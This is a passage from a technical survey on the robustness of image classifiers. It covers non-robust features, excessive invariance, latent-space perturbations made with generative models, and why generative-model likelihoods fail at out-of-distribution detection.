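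A second example from Nakkiran involves no hidden pattern. The task is to tell black images from white ones when the pixels have some noise and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel value, but a ResNet-18 that had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial perturbations to useful features. They also saw support for their view in Nakkiran's results, because the perturbations that did not transfer to other networks were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing useful. Both sides accept that the two causes exist, and the method used to search for a damaging change affects which one an experimenter finds.

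In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered pictures that all had wrong labels, and it still did better than chance on the normal test set. This suggests that the effect can occur without the perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues replied that wrong labels can also carry information about features. For example, a moderately accurate network might mistake a horse on grass for a frog because the picture is green. A second network trained on such mistakes can then learn that green suggests "frog", which is often true. The useful feature in this example is visible to people and may lie in the background.

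The most serious limit on the result comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), in which Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether non-robust features remain useful when a network learns without labels. They took pictures altered to match the features of an ordinary or an adversarially trained network, and trained new networks on them in four ways. One method used labels, and the other three trained the network to match two altered copies of a picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove noise. They then added a linear probe to each network and divided its accuracy by that of a network trained in the same way on the original pictures.

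On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, non-robust features gave a ratio of 0.65 when the network was trained with labels, but only 0.07 when it learned to match altered copies. Perturbations transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways.

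Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts rather than real features. Their results show that these patterns are a poor basis for learning about pictures in general. But the patterns came from networks trained with labels, and a faint pattern that mainly predicts a label is of little use to a network learning to fill in hidden patches. Ilyas and colleagues' finding still holds for training with labels, which is how most classifiers are made.

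Li and colleagues also found that a network trained on a "robust" training set was only about 12% accurate when they changed each pixel value by up to 4/255, using a stronger attack than the original paper had used. Removing fragile features from the data, at least by this method, therefore does not produce a reliably stable network.

### Ignoring changes that matter

If a network can predict labels from a few features, it may ignore everything else about the object. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* demonstrates this with a network that can run backwards. Its layers discard no information, so each output corresponds to exactly one picture. The output consists of the 1,000 class scores, $z_s$, and everything that the network does not use to choose a label, $z_n$. The researchers took the class scores from one picture and the rest, $\tilde{z}_n$, from another, then ran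 the network $F$ in reverse:

$$x^* = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde{z}_n).$$

The result looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network was about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet. A search for similar pictures with a ResNet-152 produced nearly the same effect, so the reversible design was not the cause.

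The paper traces the problem to the usual training objective. Once the class scores predict the training labels well, the objective doesn't reward using the remaining evidence. If fur identified nearly every otter in the training set, training would do little to make a network use the paws and tail as well.

The same mistake can show both excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance. Suppose a classifier gives a picture that looks like an otter the same class scores as a picture of a beaver. It is too sensitive to the difference between this picture and an ordinary otter picture, which should not change the label, and too invariant to the difference between this picture and the beaver picture, which should. Training against only excessive sensitivity can make excessive invariance worse, as *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports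 for networks that resist changes of limited norm.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for the layer at which networks begin to lose information that people need to recognize a picture. They made "model metamers" by starting with random noise and adjusting it until a chosen layer responded almost exactly as it did to a natural picture. Every later layer then also responded in nearly the same way. The researchers kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original picture.

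People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They recognised many of those made from early layers, but their accuracy fell for deeper layers and was near chance for the last layers of standard networks, where many metamers looked like noise. Late-layer metamers from networks trained without labels were also hard to recognise. Some changes to training or architecture made metamers easier to recognise, but late-layer metamers remained much harder than natural pictures in every network tested.

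Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, and how well they did predicted how well people did. Much of a network's insensitivity therefore seems peculiar to that network and unnecessary for the task. However, the search for metamers starts from noise and does not favour natural-looking pictures, so a metamer shows that a layer cannot distinguish two images, but not that the network would confuse two ordinary photographs.

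### Decisions from a few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, tested how few of an image's original pixels a network needs to classify it. They repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal reduced the network's confidence least. On CIFAR-10, they kept the 5% of pixels that ranked last in this masking order, about 51 out of 1,024, and replaced the rest with a constant value.

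A 20-layer ResNet labelled 92.5% of the full pictures correctly, and the same share of these sparse ones. Four people who looked at sparse pictures chosen in the same way were right 19.2% of the time, although people reach about 94% on full pictures. When 5% of pixels were chosen at random, the ResNet was right 10% of the time, no better than guessing.

For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used a faster version of the procedure and the Inception v3 network. On average, about 9% of a picture's pixels were enough for the network to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the edges of the picture. They followed the plate and the table for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and were in the sky for a traffic light.

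As with other tests that delete part of a picture, the input is unfamiliar, and the network may have used different evidence on the full picture. The procedure also searches for any pixels that are enough for the network to classify the picture, and the pixels it finds are specific to that network. A ResNet-18 correctly classified 94.8% of the sparse pictures that were chosen using its own outputs, but a second ResNet-18, trained in the same way from a different random start, correctly classified 25.8% of them.

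Carter and colleagues argue that the sparse patterns are nevertheless real regularities in the data. When they trained new networks on sparse pictures alone, the 20-layer ResNet again reached 92.5% accuracy on sparse test pictures. This evidence is limited because the pixels were selected to support a trained network's answer, so their positions could reveal that answer. Selecting pixels at random avoids this problem. Networks trained on a random 5% of pixels reached 50% accuracy, which confirms that very sparse pictures contain useful evidence, but much less than the results with selected pixels suggest.

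### Small changes that alter what people see

People may also be sensitive to small changes that nobody had known how to find. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used ResNet-50 networks, some with ordinary training and others with adversarial training, to design changes to pictures of animals in nine categories. Each change had an L2 norm of at most 30, or about 20 steps on the 0-to-255 scale for each pixel value if spread evenly over a standard input. People can still recognise pictures with random noise of that size.

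Changes designed with the ordinary network barely affected people. With changes designed using the most effective adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Such changes could also steer people towards a chosen category, such as from "dog" to "bird". People gave the chosen answer about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real picture from the chosen category had no such effect at the same norm. The results were similar for viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds.

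These changes are small in norm but visible. They add or rearrange features of another animal, so one could argue that the correct label has changed and a classifier should change its answer too. Even so, the experiment is evidence that adversarial training makes a network rely more on features that people use. The match is incomplete, since people typically needed a change about twice as large as a second network with the same training did.

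People can also sometimes recognise the evidence behind a machine's mistake. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed how a computer would label adversarial images. For most of the images, they chose the correct label far more often than chance. People can therefore sometimes see features that they do not use to name an object.

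### Fragile features and the object

A faint change may alter a label because the classifier uses a pattern that also predicts the class in new pictures. The experiment with fixed relabelling is the strongest evidence for this, because a second network could not have learned to recognise normal pictures from the quirks of the first. Nakkiran's perturbations show that such quirks can also cause a similar flip. Testing the same change on separately trained networks helps to distinguish these two causes.

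A network can use different features from people and still rely on the object itself. For example, it might identify an elephant by its skin, while people would go by its shape. The faint patterns in the relabelled pictures could be on the animal or in the background.

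## Changes made in the latent space of a generative model

In a generated picture of an otter, a small change to the latent code can turn the animal's head, make its fur wet or dim the light on the water. Researchers use such changes to test classifiers on the kinds of differences found between real photographs. The results depend on the generative model as well as the classifier, so researchers also have to check that the altered pictures still show the intended object.

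### From a latent code to an accuracy curve

In a typical test, the experimenter moves a latent code $z$ by $\Delta$ and gives the decoded picture, $G(z+\Delta)$, to the classifier. The experimenter repeats this for many pictures, increasing the length of $\Delta$, and plots accuracy against that length.

An experimenter can generate unlimited pictures from random codes, but they show things that never existed. If the code is instead found from a photograph, the correct label is known, but the generator may not reproduce the photograph exactly. The experimenter therefore also needs to measure the classifier's accuracy at $\Delta = 0$, before the code is changed, to see how many errors come from inexact reproduction alone.

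The curve also depends on whether the moves are random, worst-case or along a named direction. A worst-case search follows the classifier's gradient back through the decoder. A move along a named direction tests a single property, such as the amount of snow, the age of a face or the angle of a head.

Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, compared random and worst-case moves in latent space. A ResNet-18 labelled about 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when they were unchanged, 90.5% after random moves and 58.8% after worst-case moves, even though the random moves were about ten times as long. As with pixel noise, direction matters far more than length when there are thousands of dimensions.

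### Noise that preserves the distribution of codes

Most generative models are trained to decode codes drawn from a standard normal distribution. A code of 511 numbers drawn this way has a length of about 22.6, and the length rarely differs from this by more than 2. Adding equally strong noise raises the length to about 32, which almost never occurs in training. A classifier might then fail because the decoder produced a strange image.

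Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, avoid this by shrinking the code after adding noise of strength $\epsilon$:

$$z' = \frac{z + \epsilon\,\eta}{\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}}, \qquad \eta \sim N(0, I).$$

Each number in $z + \epsilon\eta$ has variance $1+\epsilon^2$, so dividing by $\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}$ brings the variance back to 1. The noisy codes $z'$ then have the same distribution as the original ones, however strong the noise. $z'$ stays close to $z$ when $\epsilon$ is small and is practically a new random code when $\epsilon$ is very large.

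Noise that does not change the distribution of codes cannot change the average accuracy over all pictures, so the accuracy curve should be flat. Random noise of this kind is informative only about single pictures. For one picture that an ordinary classifier got wrong after reproduction, that classifier correctly classified 82.5% of the noisy versions at $\epsilon = 0.5$, and a classifier trained with pixel noise correctly classified 92.0%.

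For worst-case moves, Buzhinsky and colleagues limit how unlikely a move may be under the same noise. They treat the noise as two operations: the code first shrinks to $\bar z = z/\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}$ and then moves by $\Delta$. The log-likelihood of the move is

$$\log p(\Delta) = c(\epsilon) - \frac{1+\epsilon^2}{2\epsilon^2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $c(\epsilon)$ does not depend on the move. Longer moves are always less likely, so a lower limit on likelihood is the same as an upper limit on length. To compare models with codes of different sizes, the researchers divide the length by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of values in the code. On this scale, a typical code has length 1.

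### Latent versions of accuracy and robustness

Buzhinsky and colleagues train a separate generative model for each class $y$, with decoder $G_y$ and a procedure $E_y$ that finds a code for a photograph. Two of their measures involve no move:

$$\text{generation accuracy} = \Pr[f(G_y(z)) = y], \qquad \text{reconstruction accuracy} = \Pr[f(G_y(E_y(x))) = y].$$

A third measure, for a single picture, is accuracy under the random noise just described. The others use the length of the shortest move that causes an error:

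$$r(z) = \min\left\{ \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}} \;:\; f\big(G_y(\bar z + \Delta)\big) \ne y \right\}.$$

The latent "adversarial severity" is the average of $r$ over many pictures. The name is misleading, because a higher value means a more stable classifier. The latent adversarial accuracy is the share of pictures with $r > \rho$, which is the worst-case accuracy for moves up to length $\rho$. Both have one version for generated pictures and one for reproductions of real photographs, which makes eight measures in all.

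Nobody can compute $r$ exactly for a real network, so the researchers use a gradient search that tries to close the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. The size of any move that changes the predicted class is an upper limit on $r$, so the search can make a classifier look more stable than it is.

### Latent robustness and ordinary accuracy

Buzhinsky and colleagues studied three tasks: recognising handwritten digits, sorting photographs of faces labelled male or female, and telling bedrooms from church exteriors. They trained five small convolutional networks for each task. The table gives results for faces, with $\epsilon = 1$ and a limit of $\rho = 0.1$. The pixel distance is the average length of the shortest damaging change the researchers found in pixel space, divided by the square root of the number of pixel values.

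| Training | Accuracy | Pixel distance | Latent distance | Latent adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.0907 | 25.7% |
| With pixel noise | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.0837 | 22.8% |
| With altered pictures | 96.5% | 0.0033 | 0.0845 | 22.0% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 95.0% | 0.0037 | 0.0757 | 16.2% |
| With altered pictures and noise | 94.7% | 0.0135 | 0.0739 | 15.7% |

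The five networks rank in the same order by latent adversarial accuracy as by ordinary accuracy. Training with noise more than tripled the pixel distance but did not increase the latent distance. Each latent figure comes from only 600 pictures, so small differences between these figures mean little.

The pattern was less consistent for bedrooms and churches. Noise training raised the pixel distance from 0.0031 to 0.0167 and lowered the latent distance from 0.0952 to 0.0841. But the network whose training was stopped early had the shortest latent distance, 0.0682, and was slightly more accurate than the noise-trained network.

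On digits, robustness to pixel changes and robustness to latent changes tended to rise together. However, the latent changes that caused errors were so large that they reached codes the generative model had not learned to decode, so this result is weaker evidence about natural changes.

The researchers later trained fifteen networks per task. The link with ordinary accuracy remained, but the evidence on pixel robustness became inconclusive because pixel robustness had a weak positive correlation with latent distance and a negative one with latent adversarial accuracy. In a small test on ImageNet classes, an adversarially trained classifier was much more robust than four others in pixel space but not very different from them in latent space. These results suggest that pixel robustness brings little latent robustness, but they don't show that the two are unrelated.

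Accuracy and latent robustness may be linked because both concern mistakes on natural pictures, though the researchers call this explanation speculative. Accuracy measures how common the mistakes are, while latent robustness measures how far away the nearest one is. If this is right, the link resembles the one Ford and colleagues found between errors in noise and the distance to the nearest error in pixel space.

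### A likely move is not a likely picture

The likelihood of a latent move depends only on the move's length. The likelihood of the resulting code depends on where the code ends up, and is highest at the centre of the latent space. The likelihood of the resulting picture also depends on how the decoder stretches that space.

When an encoder $F$ turns each picture into exactly one code and can run in reverse, as in a normalising flow, the relation is

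$$p(x) = p_z(F(x))\,\left|\det \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x}\right| .$$

The determinant accounts for the stretching. Suppose codes and pictures are single numbers, and the decoder leaves negative codes unchanged but multiplies positive ones by 10. The codes −1 and 1 both have a density of 0.24. They decode to −1 and 10. The density at −1 is still 0.24, but the density at 10 is 0.024, because the decoder has spread the same probability over a range ten times as wide.

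The face and scene models that Buzhinsky and colleagues used decode a latent code of 511 numbers into a picture with 49,152 pixel values. The pictures they can produce therefore lie on a surface of at most 511 dimensions in the space of all pictures, so the models have no density over pixel values.

A likely code can still produce a poor picture. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, about half of the shortest damaging moves for faces produced visible artefacts, even though the altered codes were more likely than the originals. The pictures looked better at $\epsilon = 1$, where the code shrinks more before the search begins.

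### Staying close to natural pictures

Researchers often describe natural images as lying on a thin surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all pixel arrays. Yüksel and colleagues report that Stutz, Hein and Schiele showed in 2019 that ordinary adversarial examples leave this surface. Stutz, Hein and Schiele suggested that this is why adversarial training reduces accuracy, and that training on adversarial examples that stay on the surface would improve it. They used a separate model for each class, combining a variational autoencoder with a generative adversarial network.

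The improvement appeared on simple datasets. When Yüksel and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training with common alterations such as flips. They suspected that imprecise reproduction of the pictures caused the lower accuracy, so they replaced the generative model with a normalising flow, which reproduces every picture exactly. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 after four kinds of training, with approximate values for unchanged pictures.

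| Training | Unchanged | Random latent moves | Worst-case latent moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 90.5% | 58.8% |
| Against pixel changes | 85% | 76.9% | 36.2% |
| With random latent moves | 96% | 94.1% | 71.2% |
| With worst-case latent moves | 97% | 94.6% | 76.4% |

Training against pixel changes made the network more vulnerable to worst-case moves in the latent space. It lost 57% of its accuracy, while the ordinary network lost 38%. The order of the four networks is again the same as on unchanged pictures.

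Training with worst-case latent changes helped most when data were scarce. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, it gave 80.4% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for ordinary training with common alterations. This is indirect evidence that the latent changes usually preserved the label, since a training set with many wrong labels would probably not have helped so much.

A flow has a code for every possible picture, including static and ordinary adversarial examples, so altered pictures can still leave the manifold even though the flow reproduces pictures exactly. Only the limit on how far the code can move keeps the result close to natural pictures, and only if the flow has learned their distribution well.

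To check this, Yüksel and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features of two sets of pictures and is lower when the sets are more alike. Compared with the CIFAR-10 training set, the distance was 3.65 for pictures altered by worst-case latent moves and 23.61 for pictures altered by a pixel attack, even though the latent moves changed the pixels far more, with an average L2 norm of 4.61 instead of 1.13. Because the distance compares whole sets, it cannot show whether each altered picture still contains the same kind of object.

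### Coarse and fine edits

The early layers of a generator mainly determine the layout of a picture and the shapes in it, and later layers add edges, colours and textures. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, used this to control what kind of change they made. Instead of moving only the input code, they altered the output of layers inside BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. If $g_i$ is layer $i$ and $a_i$ its altered output,

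$$a_i = g_i(a_{i-1}) + p_i \odot \sigma_i ,$$

where $\sigma_i$ contains the usual standard deviation of each number in that output. This scaling prevents a change from having a large effect merely because it falls on a number that normally varies little.

For each generated picture, the researchers chose a wrong class at random and searched for an alteration $p$ that would make the classifier choose that class. They began with a strict limit on the length of $p$ and relaxed it until the search succeeded. In one case, the classifier labeled a picture of a volcano "goldfish" after edits at all layers. The edits darkened the sky, added an eruption of lava and a rocky outcrop, and changed the texture of the trees.

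The table gives the average length of the alterations that succeeded. A larger number means a more stable classifier. Only numbers in the same column are comparable, because the layers differ in size.

| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | First six layers | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 85.2% | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.2% | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| ResNet-50, trained against L2 changes | 57.9% | 33 | 21 | 141 |
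| ResNet-50, trained against L-infinity changes | 55.5% | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Adversarial training made ResNet-50 much more stable under fine edits but much less stable under coarse ones. Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks rely mainly on texture, while adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and depend on the coarser features that edits to the generator's early layers change. Yin and colleagues likewise found that a network trained with noise became less accurate on foggy images.

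The adversarially trained networks were also about 20 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures, which is another possible explanation for their results on the coarse edits. But lower accuracy cannot explain the other two columns, where these networks were more stable than the ordinary ResNet-50. Whether robustness to latent changes follows ordinary accuracy therefore depends on how much fine detail the changes affect.

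### Graded snow, fog and cartoon style

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 named changes at increasing strength rather than searching for the worst change. Six involve weather or air, such as snow, fog and dust, and eight involve style, such as cartoons, paintings and tattoos.

They used Stable Diffusion, a model that generates a picture from a text description by removing noise step by step. For each class and change, they trained a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter, that pushes the output from "dog" towards "dog in snow", for example. The generator's weights then become

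$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}},$$

where the scale $s$ sets the strength. Strictly speaking, the method changes the generator's weights and leaves the initial random code alone, but it serves the same purpose as a move along a named latent direction. The adapter is active only for the last three quarters of the steps, which helps to preserve the layout.

The next table gives accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes, averaged over the 14 changes.

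| Classifier | $s=0$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 90% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| DeiT3-B, a vision transformer | 91% | 91% | 90% | 88% | 84% | 79% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 87% | 88% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 81% |
| DINOv2, ViT-L | 92% | 92% | 92% | 91% | 89% | 86% |

CLIP was less accurate than ResNet-50 on the unaltered pictures but 9 percentage points more accurate on the most strongly altered ones. Accuracy on unaltered pictures is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on altered ones when models differ greatly in their training. Within the DeiT3 family, however, larger models did better on altered pictures mainly because they were more accurate on unaltered ones. When Dünkel and colleagues adjusted for this, larger models did no better than smaller ones.

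A single average can hide differences in where models fail. For each series of pictures, the researchers recorded the failure point, the smallest scale at which the classifier was wrong. With snow, failures increased gradually as the scale increased, while with cartoon style, many occurred at a scale of about 1.5. With painting style, a standard vision transformer did better than the other models at low scales and worse at high scales.

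### Checking labels, artefacts and step size

Buzhinsky and colleagues did not ask people to label the altered pictures, and they point out that the sex of a person who does not exist is not well defined. Their measures therefore record changes in the classifier's answer, which are not necessarily mistakes.

Dunn and colleagues had five people judge each picture and used the majority answer. In a typical experiment, the judges rejected about 53 of 192 pictures before any alteration, because the generator had not produced a recognisable member of the intended class. For over 80% of the remaining pictures, edits across all layers changed the classifier's answer but not the judges'. The judges saw the original beside the altered picture, which may have made them more willing to accept the original label.

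Dünkel and colleagues relied mainly on an automatic filter. It uses features from CLIP and DINOv2 to compare each picture with text descriptions and with the unaltered picture, and rejects the picture if at least two of four comparisons fail. On pictures that people had labelled, it removed 88% of those that no longer showed the class and 12% of the valid ones. A filter based only on CLIP's text comparison removed 90% of the invalid pictures but also 36% of the valid ones, so it would have made the test easier by discarding many hard but valid pictures.

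The final benchmark contains 192,168 of the 420,000 generated pictures. In a random sample of 300, people found three that did not show the intended class. The filter may still favour CLIP and DINOv2, because it uses their features to decide which pictures to discard. This could partly explain their small losses in accuracy.

The correct label can also become debatable while the object remains recognisable. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that some of the abrupt failures with cartoon style occur because ImageNet has a class called "comic book". A drawing of a fox still shows a fox, but "comic book" is also a defensible label for it.

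The size of a latent step is no easier to interpret than the size of a pixel change. In the face experiments with $\epsilon = 1$, shrinking the code moved it by 0.29 towards the centre of the latent space, and the pictures still looked much like the originals. A further move of about 0.09 in a chosen direction changed the label. Damaging moves of similar latent length changed the pixels more for noise-trained classifiers than for ordinary ones, so a comparison of the classifiers can give a different result in pixel space.

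Equal steps along a named direction also change the picture by unequal amounts. When Dünkel and colleagues raised the scale by 0.5, the picture's CLIP similarity to the description of the change increased in only 73% of cases. People could clearly identify the change in 24% of pictures at scale 1 and 84% at scale 2.5. The accuracy curves may therefore start flat as much because the changes are barely present as because the classifiers are stable.

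The researchers also compared the generated changes with real ones. They trained a ResNet-50 on ten kinds of object and tested it on pictures with generated weather and photographs of real weather. Its accuracy on the generated pictures stayed near 95% up to a scale of 1.5 and then began to fall. Its accuracy on the real photographs was 68.4%, but these also contained hidden or cut-off objects and had lower image quality, so weather alone may not explain the difference. Further training on the generated pictures raised another ResNet-50's accuracy on a collection of real drawings, sculptures and other renditions from 27.3% to 37.6%, which suggests that the generated changes share something with real ones.

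### What a latent change can show about features

Pixel changes that make a classifier fail often look like noise to people, but the decoder turns a latent change into one an experimenter can interpret, such as added snow. If accuracy falls steadily as snow increases but barely changes as the picture becomes more like a painting, the classifier depends on something that snow hides or alters and the painting style leaves intact.

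Worst-case moves can also hint at which parts of an object a classifier relies on. Yüksel and colleagues saw that the moves masked the windows in some pictures of cars. They suggest that the classifier may have used windows as a shortcut, and that training on these pictures forces it to learn the shape of the car. If it did use this shortcut, the classifier was relying on too little of the car rather than on its surroundings.

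However, moving along a latent direction seldom changes only one property of an image. A generative model trained on photographs learns which properties occur together, so a step that adds snow may also change the light, the background and the animal's coat. Dünkel and colleagues warn that they cannot always attribute a failure to the change they intended. The altered volcano had a different sky and slope, and either could have contributed to the classifier's answer, "goldfish".

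An experimenter could help to separate these effects by using a mask to paste the altered volcano into the original scene, and the original volcano into the altered scene, then checking which picture changes the label. The pasted edges would need the same controls as in background-swapping experiments, but the changes to each region would be more natural than added noise or a flat grey background.

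## How image likelihood responds to the same changes

Image likelihood, as estimated by a generative model, is an unreliable test of whether an altered picture is still an ordinary one, because it mostly reflects how predictable the picture's fine detail is. Blur raises it, and faint noise lowers it sharply. Models trained on animals and vehicles also give higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to the kinds of pictures they were trained on.

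### Calculating the likelihood

For a normalising flow, which turns a picture $x$ into a code $F(x)$, the formula given earlier becomes a sum of two parts when written with logarithms:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(F(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x}\right| .$$

The first part is the log-density of the code, and the second measures how much $F$ stretches the space around the picture.

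An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN goes through the picture row by row and predicts each value from the ones before it:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

A diffusion model learns to remove noise, and its likelihood takes more work to obtain. What it has learned also defines a smooth, reversible path that carries a picture $x_0$ to a point $x_T$ that looks like pure noise. If $v$ is the velocity along this path,

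$$\log p(x_0) = \log p_T(x_T) + \int_0^T \operatorname{div} v(x_t,t)\,dt .$$

The divergence, div, measures how fast neighbouring points spread apart, so the integral plays the same role as the stretching term of a flow. Diffusion models usually generate pictures by a different, partly random process, for which researchers generally report only a lower bound on the likelihood.

*Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) avoids the integral by training a network to output the log-density directly. The network scored 50,000 small images in 12 seconds, whereas the usual calculation would have taken more than three hours.

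### Why fine detail dominates

Suppose a model predicts each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture with a normal distribution of standard deviation $s = 0.004$, about one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Now add noise with standard deviation $\tau = 0.0064$, which is hard to see. If the predictions stay the same, the noise increases the average squared error by $\tau^2$, so each value loses

$$\frac{\tau^2}{2s^2} = \frac{0.0064^2}{2\times 0.004^2} = 1.28 \text{ nats}$$

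of log-likelihood. (A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, equal to 1.44 bits.) Over the whole picture, the loss is about 3,900 nats.

By comparison, giving the model the picture's class label, one of ten, can improve its average log-likelihood by at most $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, which is about 0.001 bits per dimension. A model that did not distinguish otters from lorries at all could still come extremely close to the best possible score on its training objective.

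The effect of noise on likelihood also depends on the picture. In a picture full of gravel or leaves, the model's predictions might have a standard deviation of 0.04 instead of 0.004. The same noise would then lower the log-likelihood by only 39 nats, a hundredth as much. Faint noise therefore lowers the likelihood of smooth pictures far more than that of textured ones. The calculation exaggerates the effect of stronger noise, because a real model can widen its predictions when the neighbouring pixels are noisy.

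### House numbers that look likelier than the training data

Researchers had proposed using likelihood to screen out unfamiliar inputs before they reach a classifier. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this can fail badly. They trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10 and then measured the likelihood it assigned to other pictures, using a scale on which lower numbers mean a higher likelihood.

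| Pictures | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| House numbers, test | 2.389 |
| A single flat colour | 0.589 |

The gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between the two test sets corresponds to a density about $2^{3300}$ times as high for a house number as for a CIFAR-10 picture. A PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder also gave house numbers higher likelihoods, and averaging five separately trained flows made almost no difference. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood.

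Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result by the spread of the pixel values. Let $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_p$ be the covariance matrices of the new and the training pictures, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $\log p$ at their shared mean. Then, approximately,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_p[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\big(H(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_p)\big).$$

If the log-density curves downwards from the mean, pictures that vary less around it have a higher average likelihood. Pictures of house numbers have roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance, so the formula correctly predicts that their average likelihood is higher. It also correctly predicts that moving all the pixel values towards grey raises the likelihood.

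Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found a simple counterexample. They added slight noise to the house numbers, and a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 then gave them lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 pictures. The variance of the house numbers had barely changed, from 0.05023 to 0.05027, and was still well below the 0.06262 of CIFAR-10. Variance therefore cannot be the main explanation. (Their text gives the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but an increase of 0.00004 fits a standard deviation of 0.0064.)

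The earlier calculation gives a reversal of about the right size. An average of 2.389 bits per dimension corresponds to normal predictions with a standard deviation of about 0.005. Noise of 0.0064 would add 1.2 bits, for a total of about 3.6, just above the 3.464 for CIFAR-10. This check is rough because some pixels are much easier to predict than others and the two studies trained separate models.

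### Complexity, neighbouring pixels and volume

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) attribute the anomaly to how simple a picture is. They tested this by averaging pictures of random static over square blocks of increasing size, up to a single block that filled the picture. The likelihood rose at every step, although none of these pictures depicted anything.

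They then used the size of a picture's compressed file to estimate its complexity. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood was below −0.9 across a dozen collections of pictures. Sorting the pictures from smallest to largest file would therefore put them in almost the same order as sorting them from highest to lowest likelihood.

This suggests a correction. With $L(x)$ as the compressed size in bits per dimension, and the likelihood in the same unit, the score is

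$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D} - L(x).$$

A high score means that the model describes the picture poorly compared with a general-purpose compressor. To test the score, Serrà and colleagues calculated the chance that it rates a picture from another collection as more unfamiliar than one from CIFAR-10. Guessing would give 0.5. When the Glow model was tested on pictures of house numbers, the chance rose from 0.083 with likelihood alone to 0.950 with the corrected score.

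The correction helped much less when only the content differed. CIFAR-100 contains similar small photographs of other classes, and with PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, the correction raised the chance for these pictures only from 0.526 to 0.535. Removing the effect of complexity evidently left little information about which objects the pictures showed.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside flows for the mechanism. Glow and a similar flow, RealNVP, use coupling layers, which split their input into two parts. A layer leaves part $a$ unchanged and transforms part $b$:

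$$b' = \big(b + t(a)\big)\odot e^{s(a)} .$$

A small network computes $s$ and $t$ from $a$. The layer adds the sum of the values in $s(a)$ to the log-likelihood, so training favors large values. But large values also magnify $b'$, which makes the code less likely unless $t(a)$ nearly cancels $b$. The likelihood is therefore high when the layer can predict $b$ from $a$.

In many layers, $a$ and $b$ are alternate pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every pixel in $b$ has neighbours in $a$. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any picture. A RealNVP trained only on pictures of clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well. The values of $s$ were largest in plain backgrounds and large patches of one colour.

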